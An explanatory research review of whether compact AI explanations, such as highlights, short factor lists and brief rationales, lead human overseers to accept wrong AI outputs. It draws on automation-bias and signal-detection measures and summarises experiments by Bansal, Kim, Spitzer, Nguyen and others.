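# Do crisp, sparse explanations cause human overseers to overtrust AI outputs?

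## What counts as overtrust, and what makes an explanation crisp or sparse?

An overseer is anyone who must decide whether to accept, reject or correct an AI output, like a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a programmer reviewing generated code. Few overseers have time to go through everything the output depends on, so interfaces give them a shorter explanation, such as a few highlighted phrases, a list of the main factors or a sentence of reasons. The worry is that these compact explanations make overseers more likely to accept wrong outputs.

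In a hypothetical case, a paralegal asks an AI system whether a tenant may end a forty-page lease early. The system answers yes, highlights three phrases in the lease ("break clause", "after twelve months", "written notice") and adds one sentence saying that clause 14 lets the tenant end the lease after twelve months on written notice. Clause 14 does give the tenant that right, but an unhighlighted schedule near the end removes it from any tenant who is behind on the rent. This tenant is two months behind, so the answer is wrong. The paralegal reads the three phrases, confirms that clause 14 matches the system's description, and accepts the answer.

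The paralegal might have accepted the answer even without the highlights or the reason, or might have believed it before asking. Perhaps the paralegal accepts nearly everything the system produces, which would be sensible if the system is rarely wrong. If the display did play a part, the cause could be the small number of highlights, the brevity of the reason or the flat "yes" at the top. Testing each possibility requires a different comparison.

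### What can be short about an explanation

People use "crisp" and "sparse" for at least four properties, and an explanation can have one of them without the others.

A highlight is a word, phrase or image region that the display marks as important to the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked crowd workers whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and for some of them marked the words that had most influenced a classifier's prediction. The full review stayed on the screen, so the highlights only suggested where to look.

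A short list of input factors can give the reader less information. A model that estimates house prices may use dozens of facts about a house, while the display shows only the three that moved the estimate most. SHAP, a widely used method, assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The designer then decides how many shares to show and, separately, which ones. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted SHAP to highlight information that complements what the human already has, which changes the selection without needing to change the number shown.

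A rationale is text that gives reasons for an answer, whether or not those reasons produced it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" in this loose sense, for the supporting details that a language model adds to its answer by default, and they warn that these details need not reflect how the model reached the answer. Rationales also vary in length, and a short one may still be complete, as in "The number is even and greater than two, so it is not prime."

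Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and the user sees a summary of that intermediate text. The summary is short relative to the trace, even when it is long for a rationale. A 400-word summary of a 20,000-word trace, for example, leaves out 98 per cent of the text. The important thing is which steps it omits, and readers can't tell that from the word count.

Explanations also differ in what they contain. An explanation of the lease might contain evidence (the wording of clause 14), reasoning (why clause 14 settles the matter), a verdict (yes) and a confidence score (93 per cent). Changing the format tends to change several of these at once. A designer who cuts a five-sentence rationale to one will probably remove a quotation and a caveat. Adding highlights to a bare answer provides evidence, but it also implies that the unmarked text matters less.

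Experimenters also differ in what they count as an explanation and what they compare it with, so "the effect of explanations" can mean different things in different papers. In the beer-review task, the comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of adding highlights to those two. Kim and colleagues treat clickable sources as separate from the explanation, but grant that one could count them as part of it.

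### Trust, reliance and automation bias

"Overtrust" in ordinary speech covers both a feeling and an action. Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in the AI, while reliance is what the person does with its output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation anyway, as the best option available. The paralegal, facing a deadline at six in the evening, could likewise follow the AI's output despite distrusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance other than trust.

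People's reported trust in an AI only partly predicts how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A finding that highlights raise people's trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that highlights make them accept more wrong outputs.

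Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on automation, called these misuse and disuse. We can't measure either one by how often an overseer agrees with the AI. If a system gets 95 answers in 100 right, an overseer who accepts 95 of them may have accepted exactly the right ones, or may have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct answers.

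Many experiments nevertheless report agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the agreement fraction (how often people's decisions match the AI's advice) and the switch fraction (how often people adopt the AI's advice after first disagreeing with it). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

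Research on cockpits and control rooms gave rise to the idea of automation bias, that an automated recommendation might replace a person's own search for information. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka describes a much-cited experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action on six others.

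Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65 per cent, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was really 94. Measured by questionnaire, they trusted the aid too little, even though they relied on it too much in practice.

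The aid also improved students' overall performance, though it introduced a new kind of mistake. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The 65 per cent figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no directives to follow, and Skitka offers it only as a baseline.

Professional pilots showed the same gap between opinion and action. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in a related simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, but later said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

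Researchers in this tradition distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong directive, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it. The paralegal's mistake has elements of both, because it involved accepting a wrong verdict and missing a schedule that the display left unmarked. Skitka used scenarios set in aeroplanes, cars and a nuclear plant to study whether people in such cases never look at the other information or look at it and discount it. Parasuraman and Manzey linked automation bias to the related idea of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

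### Acceptance rates, sensitivity and response bias

To measure overtrust, researchers need AI outputs whose correctness they already know. A judge is an overseer whose verdicts researchers score against known answers in an experiment or rating task. The judge's correct acceptance rate is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts as right, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right. The false acceptance rate matters most for overtrust, but it is defined only for questions that have a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer to score against.

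An explanation can raise the false acceptance rate by making wrong outputs harder to tell from right ones, or by making the judge readier to say "correct" to everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with telling two kinds of stimuli apart, measures these two effects separately. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI.

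In this model, each output gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, and the distributions for right and wrong outputs overlap. The two distributions are assumed to be bell curves of equal width. The judge accepts an output when the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres.

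d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1. A judge with a d′ of zero accepts wrong outputs at the same rate as right ones. The value of c is negative for a judge inclined to accept outputs and positive for one inclined to reject them.

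Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges check 100 right and 100 wrong outputs with no explanation, then a comparable set with three highlights on each output.

| | No explanation | Three highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05 | 1.036 − 0 = 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.52 |

The judges have lowered their threshold for accepting outputs, right or wrong, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, has not changed. There is experimental evidence of such a shift. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance whether or not the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

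Accuracy alone can hide overtrust. In the invented example, it falls only from 70 to 67.5 per cent, because half the outputs are wrong. If the same judges reviewed a system that was right nine times in ten, their accuracy would rise from 70 to 81.5 per cent, even though they would still accept 50 of every 100 errors, up from 30. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments in their set reported the accuracy of final decisions, making it the most common measure.

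Whether a more lenient cut-off for accepting AI outputs is a mistake depends on the consequences of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, defines overreliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes. Someone checking drug doses should have a stricter cut-off than someone sorting holiday photographs. That seems like good advice for setting a cut-off, but it makes overreliance depend on a judgement about the consequences of errors, which isn't needed to report a false acceptance rate.

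Papers differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts a hit when a person follows correct advice, whereas *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts one when a person catches an error. Switching conventions reverses the sign of c but does not change d′, so comparing c across papers requires checking which convention each uses. Small samples can also make z infinite, as when a judge sees six wrong outputs and accepts none, for a false acceptance rate of zero. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 6 into 0.5 out of 7, or about 7 per cent.

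None of these figures distinguishes a paralegal whom the AI persuaded from one who already thought the tenant could leave. To make that distinction, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people take the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

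Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets of people who received AI advice without explanations, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People accepted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34 per cent of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80 per cent. In the formulas, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and markedly reluctant to change their answers. People can therefore fail by relying on AI too little as well as too much, and an explanation that made these people more willing to accept advice might help them.

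One drawback of the two-answer method is that it excludes every case in which the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use a more traditional definition that counts such a case as overreliance if the error remains, while ten others follow Schemmer's approach and exclude it. Excluding these cases makes sense for finding out whether the AI changed somebody's mind, but not for telling an employer how many errors get past the overseer. It also discards cases in which a good explanation might have exposed a shared mistake. Another drawback is that the method makes people work through the problem before they see the AI's answer, which the paralegal never did.

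### What a causal claim needs

To show that three highlights caused the paralegal's error, a researcher would have to know what similar people do with the same lease and the same wrong answer without the highlights. Randomly assigning people to a format avoids the bias that can arise when they choose their own, since those who open the long explanation may already have been suspicious.

A study needs one group that sees the AI's answer with no explanation. Without it, comparing a short rationale with a long one shows only which leads to more false acceptances, not whether either is better or worse than no explanation. If the other groups see a confidence score, this group should see it too. Another group that works without AI would show how many of the errors people make unaided, and therefore how much of the false acceptance is due to overreliance rather than the difficulty of the task.

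The formats should also carry the same content, which is by far the hardest condition to meet. Highlights can meet it because everyone gets the same text and only the marks differ. For rationales, the experimenter can write a long version that uses more words but adds no new reasons. Reasoning summaries cannot strictly meet the condition, since a summary always leaves something out. The best option for them is probably to compare two summaries of equal length, one that keeps the faulty step of the reasoning trace and one that drops it. Any difference in false acceptance then comes from the omission, and a separate comparison can test the effect of length.

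Kim and colleagues came close to this kind of design with 308 participants. They independently varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Every format therefore appeared with both right and wrong answers, so each format's acceptance rate can be calculated separately for the two. An experiment that shows people only right answers, or that pairs all its wrong answers with the weakest explanations, cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the answers.

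## Does adding any explanation make people accept more wrong outputs?

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues showed why a run of experiments up to 2020 could not settle whether people accept more wrong outputs when an AI explains its answers than when it gives only the answers. In those experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone. This seemed to support the many researchers who expected explanations to make people accept fewer wrong outputs. They reasoned that an explanation shows the overseer what an answer rests on, so a bad reason should reveal a bad answer.

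### Why a stronger AI hides overreliance

Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies, comparing the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In all eight, the AI alone was much more accurate than people alone, so explanations could raise people's scores just by making them agree with the AI more often, whether they understood its reasons or simply stopped thinking. In one study, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so they would have done better still by following it on every review.

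To separate persuasion from understanding, the researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that people could not do better by following it blindly. The AI judged 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews and was right on 84 per cent in each set, while people in pilot tests scored 87 and 85 per cent. On 20 reasoning questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the AI scored 65 per cent and people 67.

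About 100 crowd workers took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and others saw an explanation as well. The explanation was a set of highlights for the reviews and an argument of at most two sentences for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers condensed each argument from a preparation book or wrote it to match. The arguments for the AI's wrong answers therefore had the same tone and length as those for its right answers.

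On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence score raised that to 89 per cent. Adding highlights for the predicted answer resulted in 88 per cent, a difference well within chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other.

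Overall accuracy can stay the same even when people accept more wrong outputs, because the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews. A gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the 42 reviews the AI got right offsets a loss of more than five points on the 8 it got wrong.

On the book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors on these reviews unaided, and they saw after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people learned to discount the AI after seeing a few obvious mistakes. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of the book-review participants described mostly ignoring it, compared with 11 per cent on the LSAT. The paper's significance tests compare overall accuracy, not accuracy on the AI's errors alone, so the harm on the other two tasks is better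 read as a pattern than as a precise measurement.

### Explanations written by language models

Highlights from a 2021 classifier are crude compared with the fluent paragraphs that language models now write. In the summer of 2024, Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to write one right and one wrong answer to each of twelve factual questions, and to support each answer with a paragraph of up to 180 words. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

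The table shows the share of answers participants accepted in each format. The last two columns show sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from those shares. These estimates are rough because the shares pool all participants and questions.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
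| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ in the first two rows means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong.

Adding an explanation raised the false acceptance rate by 4.6 points without sources and by 8.7 points with them. With 308 answers behind each figure, the smaller increase could easily be chance, but the average of the two, about 6.7 points, is less likely to be. Explanations also raised the correct acceptance rate, by 11.0 points without sources and 6.5 points with them. In both comparisons c fell by about a quarter, while d′ rose slightly in one and fell slightly in the other. On these figures, explanations made people more willing to accept answers without making them clearly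 worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI gave a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor sources, 65.3 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent when it gave an explanation. In real use, asking a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to discover an error. The experiment could not count errors that people would have caught this way, because the AI never replied.

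Adding sources to a bare answer, by contrast, lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6.2. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. Part of that gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which readers can't always count on. Adding an explanation alongside the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 per cent to 76.9, which undid most of the sources' benefit on those answers.

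The content of an explanation still mattered. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so Brazil had roughly half. People accepted 83.3 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, even though the contradictory explanations gave them the means to refute the answer. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

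A later experiment found a similar rise in agreement on a different kind of task. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw nothing more. Three others also read a narrative explanation, each in a different style: neutral, persuasive, or what the researchers requested as "propaganda and logical fallacies".

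Explanations changed how often people followed the prediction but did not measurably change accuracy. The effect on following was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. The neutral narrative produced the clearest increase over the prediction alone. The propaganda version produced a smaller increase, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. Rhetoric is unlikely to have caused the increase, since the plainest text had the strongest effect.

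When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that agreement had risen as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, and in some cases more. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the paper appeared. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and got narratives that differed in tone in much the same way, but they did not test these on people.

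### Does the text need to say anything relevant?

Even an irrelevant explanation might raise confidence in an answer if explanations work partly by making answers look supported. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results can suggest what to test on people but can't show how people behave.

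The models estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with a narrative about the forecast in question, and 3.90 with a narrative written for a different week. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases. Both increases in confidence were small, and the one for the mismatched narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

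In another test, the researchers corrupted the data behind some forecasts, for example by giving winter weeks implausibly low past consumption. The narratives described the corrupted data as though it made sense. The models flagged 30 per cent of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when given no narrative, but only 15 per cent when given one. Lukassen and colleagues interpret this as false reassurance that masks the forecast's failure.

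However, the models also correctly called 98.3 per cent of sound forecasts reliable, up from 95.0. Treating "reliable" as acceptance, d′ is about 1.1 with and without the narratives, while c falls from about −1.1 to −1.6. The narratives seem to have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, whether or not it was sound, much as explanations made Kim's participants more likely to accept answers.

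### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) had 160 people identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no help, one saw only the AI's answer, and two saw the answer with an explanation of up to three sentences. The explanation fitted the answer for one of these two groups but not for the other. The experiment measures what people learn from wrong explanations. It can't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because the AI's answers were always right.

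| | Correct with the AI's help | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues describe a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task on their own, but the evidence for that impairment is fairly weak. When people later did the task alone, those who had read incorrect explanations scored about 9 points below those who had read correct ones, a difference that was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (corrected p = 0.085). They scored only 2 points below people who had seen no explanation, a gap that could easily be chance. The lower scores on this test therefore mostly reflect the lack of the learning benefit that correct explanations provided.

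The harm was clearer when participants described the three styles in their own words and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who had read incorrect explanations scored 54.6 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent for those who had seen only the answers, a significant difference. This matters for oversight because someone who has learned the wrong features of Art Deco will be less able to notice when the AI misidentifies a building, although nobody tested whether this happens.

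### Experiments that found no effect, or a benefit

Several experiments found no sign that explanations increase overreliance. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions helped, and people had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations did not significantly change that ability.

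*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a more direct null result, because it measured the false acceptance rate itself. Adding a language model's analyses to the AI's recommendation did not significantly change this rate, whether people saw the analyses all at once or one after another. This result can't rule out a rise of a few points, which is about what would be expected from Kim's figures.

The strongest counterexample also comes from LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while those who also read a language model's explanation answered 72.5 per cent correctly. The AI alone scored 60 per cent. People who read the language model's explanation agreed with the AI on 89.2 per cent of the questions it got right and reached the correct answer on 47.5 per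 cent of those it got wrong, both the highest figures for any kind of help in the study. Explanations by human experts raised overall accuracy only to 55.5 per cent.

These results are hard to reconcile with Bansal's, where explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors on the same type of question. The difference may come from who wrote the explanations. Bansal's team wrote a sensible-sounding argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer to a logic question may have a visible gap. That would fit both Kim's findings about contradictions and the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

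### What the meta-analyses can and cannot show

Meta-analyses of explanations, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly measure how well people perform with AI. Very few of the underlying experiments report poolable data on how often people accept wrong outputs. According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer's group found that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve performance over the AI's prediction alone.

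Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to performance. They suggest that researchers turn to other questions, but that would be premature for overreliance, since two opposite effects like those Bansal and colleagues found can cancel out in overall performance.

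Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same set of studies by whether participants learned the right answer after each case. They compared each human-AI team with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, and measured the gap in standard deviations. With explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse by 0.31. With both, they did better by 0.30, but its uncertainty range includes zero and it rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 without feedback.

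None of these studies randomly varied the feedback, so something else about them may be responsible. Feedback isn't enough on its own, because Bansal's and Marusich's participants received it after every case and explanations didn't improve overall accuracy in either experiment. Many real overseers get no such feedback, or get it months later.

The newest meta-analysis looks more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in studies where the AI gave explanations. But Bansal and colleagues had criticised this comparison with working alone five years earlier. If the AI is better than the person, people who simply agree with it more will show a larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because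 studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

### How large and how general is the effect?

In Kim's experiment, which gives the most usable estimate, people accepted wrong answers roughly 5 to 9 percentage points more often when the answers came with an explanation. That increase is modest compared with the 78 per cent of wrong answers they accepted without one. Most of the overreliance in that experiment came from the difficulty of the questions and the plausibility of the answers.

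Even a modest rise in accepted errors can matter when an overseer checks many outputs, although the benefits grow too. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and explanations shift acceptance by the averages in Kim's data. People would accept about 83 more right answers and about 3 more wrong ones. The explanations would do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it easily might be with drug doses.

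The effect appeared for highlights, two-sentence arguments and full paragraphs, so it does not depend on brevity. It weakened or reversed where people could see the AI's mistakes, as in the book reviews, or where the explanation exposed a flaw. The participants were mostly crowd workers with little at stake, and the language-model text in the experiments by Kim, Marusich and Spitzer all came from GPT-4o. A stronger model will probably contradict itself less often, which would remove one of the few cues that made Kim's participants more sceptical.

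## Do highlights and short lists of factors hide a model's mistakes?

Students who checked a language model's worked answers accepted about 28 per cent of the wrong ones in plain text and 45 per cent when the same text had coloured highlights, a larger increase than the 5 to 9 percentage points in Kim's experiment. The evidence against short lists of factors is weaker. In the largest set of experiments, whether a model used two factors or eight made little difference, but people were worse at correcting its large errors when they could see how much weight it gave each factor.

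### The same answer with and without colour

The experiment with students comes from *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025). A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a language model writes before answering. The researchers prompt the model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then to put matching tags around those facts wherever its working uses them. The interface turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the working back to the question. The researchers expected this to make checking faster and more accurate.

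The study used 120 tagged answers, 60 to arithmetic word problems and 60 to questions about a passage of text. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Removing the tags produced a plain version of each answer with the same wording. Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

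| | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| d′ | 0.800 − (−0.589) = 1.39 | 1.015 − (−0.121) = 1.14 |
| c | −½ (0.800 − 0.589) = −0.11 | −½ (1.015 − 0.121) = −0.45 |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students with highlights finished about a quarter faster and recognised slightly more of the right answers than students with plain text. But they caught only 54.8 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2 per cent for the plain-text group. Response bias (c) changed most, from nearly neutral to clearly lenient, meaning that students with highlights were more inclined to accept an answer as right. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, fell by a smaller amount.

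Results varied widely between students. The share of wrong answers that a student caught had a spread of 30 points with highlights and 22 without, partly because each student saw only about five wrong answers. If those spreads are standard deviations and the students were split about evenly between the two formats, the 17-point rise in false acceptance is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. By the same rough estimate, the shift in c is probably real and the fall in d′ is uncertain.

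One scoring rule may have exaggerated the effect. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer "incorrect", reasoning that failing to verify an answer suggests low confidence in it. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have lowered their acceptance rate. But if time-outs were equally common for right and wrong answers, a rate of about 7 per cent would explain the whole gap on right answers and only 3 of the 17 points on wrong ones. Time-outs could explain much more than that only if they were concentrated on the wrong answers, which is possible because faulty working may take longer to sort out.

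The experiment tests highlighting, not brevity, because everyone read the full question and working. It doesn't really test sparse highlighting either, since on six other tasks the models tagged an average of about ten phrases in each question and twelve in each answer. Nobody has used this set-up to compare three highlights with twenty.

### Errors that the students accepted

Nguyen and colleagues give examples of wrong answers that students accepted. In one, the question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned a 46-yard and a 19-yard kick and, a few sentences later, a 37-yard kick that ended the game. The model highlighted the first two but not the third, and answered "two". The paralegal made nearly the same mistake with the lease.

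In other examples, the model highlighted all the right facts and then misused them. In one problem, a music festival costs 420, a youth club will pay a fifth of it and the organiser has 90, so the organiser still needs 246. The model calculated the club's share correctly but did not subtract it, and answered 330. In another problem, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A reader who checks every coloured number against the question will find that they all match, because the model made its errors after copying the facts, and the highlights cannot mark a step that the model left out.

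The same model writes the answer and chooses the highlights, so if it overlooks a fact, it usually won't highlight it either. The highlights are therefore least helpful when the model has missed something, which is when readers most need them. The models in this experiment date from 2024. Newer ones seldom miscount field goals, so overseers today would see fewer errors of this kind, though the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

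### When highlights help overall

Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and on that mixture highlights lowered the students' overall accuracy from 75.5 to 69.7 per cent. Most systems in use are right more often than that. If a share p of the answers is right, highlights change overall accuracy by

5.7p − 17.4(1 − p) percentage points,

which is positive only when p is above about 0.75. Below that level, the extra errors that people accept outnumber the extra right answers.

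Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. With plain text, people like these students would accept about 709 of the right answers and 28 of the wrong ones, and checking everything would take about 17 hours. With highlights, they would accept about 760 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and checking would take about 13 hours. They would accept 51 more right answers but also miss 17 more errors, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong would rise from 3.8 to 5.6 per cent.

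On these figures, and ignoring the time saved, highlights do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is about six. The same calculation gave a threshold of about 25 for the explanations in Kim's experiment, so highlights look considerably worse. This may still overstate their value, because it assumes that the uncertain gain on right answers is real. If it isn't, highlights lower overall accuracy however good the system is, and their only benefit is speed.

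Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic. They combined the students' scores with the accuracy of five models on 17 benchmarks, and estimated that people would verify answers 3.3 points more accurately with highlights. But that estimate also includes the effect of tagging on the models' own answers. Asking a model to tag key facts makes it more accurate, by 2.6 points on average in arithmetic, and checking is easier when more answers are right. A designer could keep this gain without showing highlights by having the model write the tags and then removing them, as the researchers did for their plain version. On a set of spatial puzzles, where the models were right only 59 to 72 per cent of the time with tagging, estimated verification accuracy was lower with highlights for all five models.

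The researchers also gave highlighted and plain answers to language models acting as checkers, and found no consistent effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini caught fewer wrong answers when the text had highlight tags, but Llama 3.2 90B caught more, 59.6 per cent with tags and 47.2 per cent without. Results from AI checkers are therefore a poor guide to how highlights will affect people.

### Shading highlights by confidence

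Nguyen and colleagues suggest that showing doubtful highlights in fainter colours might reduce overtrust. They had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate each highlight as low, medium or high confidence in 240 answers, half of them wrong. It gave low ratings to 13.8 per cent of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0 per cent in right ones.

No one saw the shaded version, so the test measured only whether the ratings differ between right and wrong answers. The difference is too small for a reader to rely on, since even in wrong answers 73.0 per cent of highlights got a high rating and would appear in full colour. Many faint highlights would also appear in right answers, because there are more right answers. If nine in ten answers are right, and right and wrong answers have the same number of highlights on average, about four in five faint highlights would be in right answers. Overseers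 might soon learn to ignore them.

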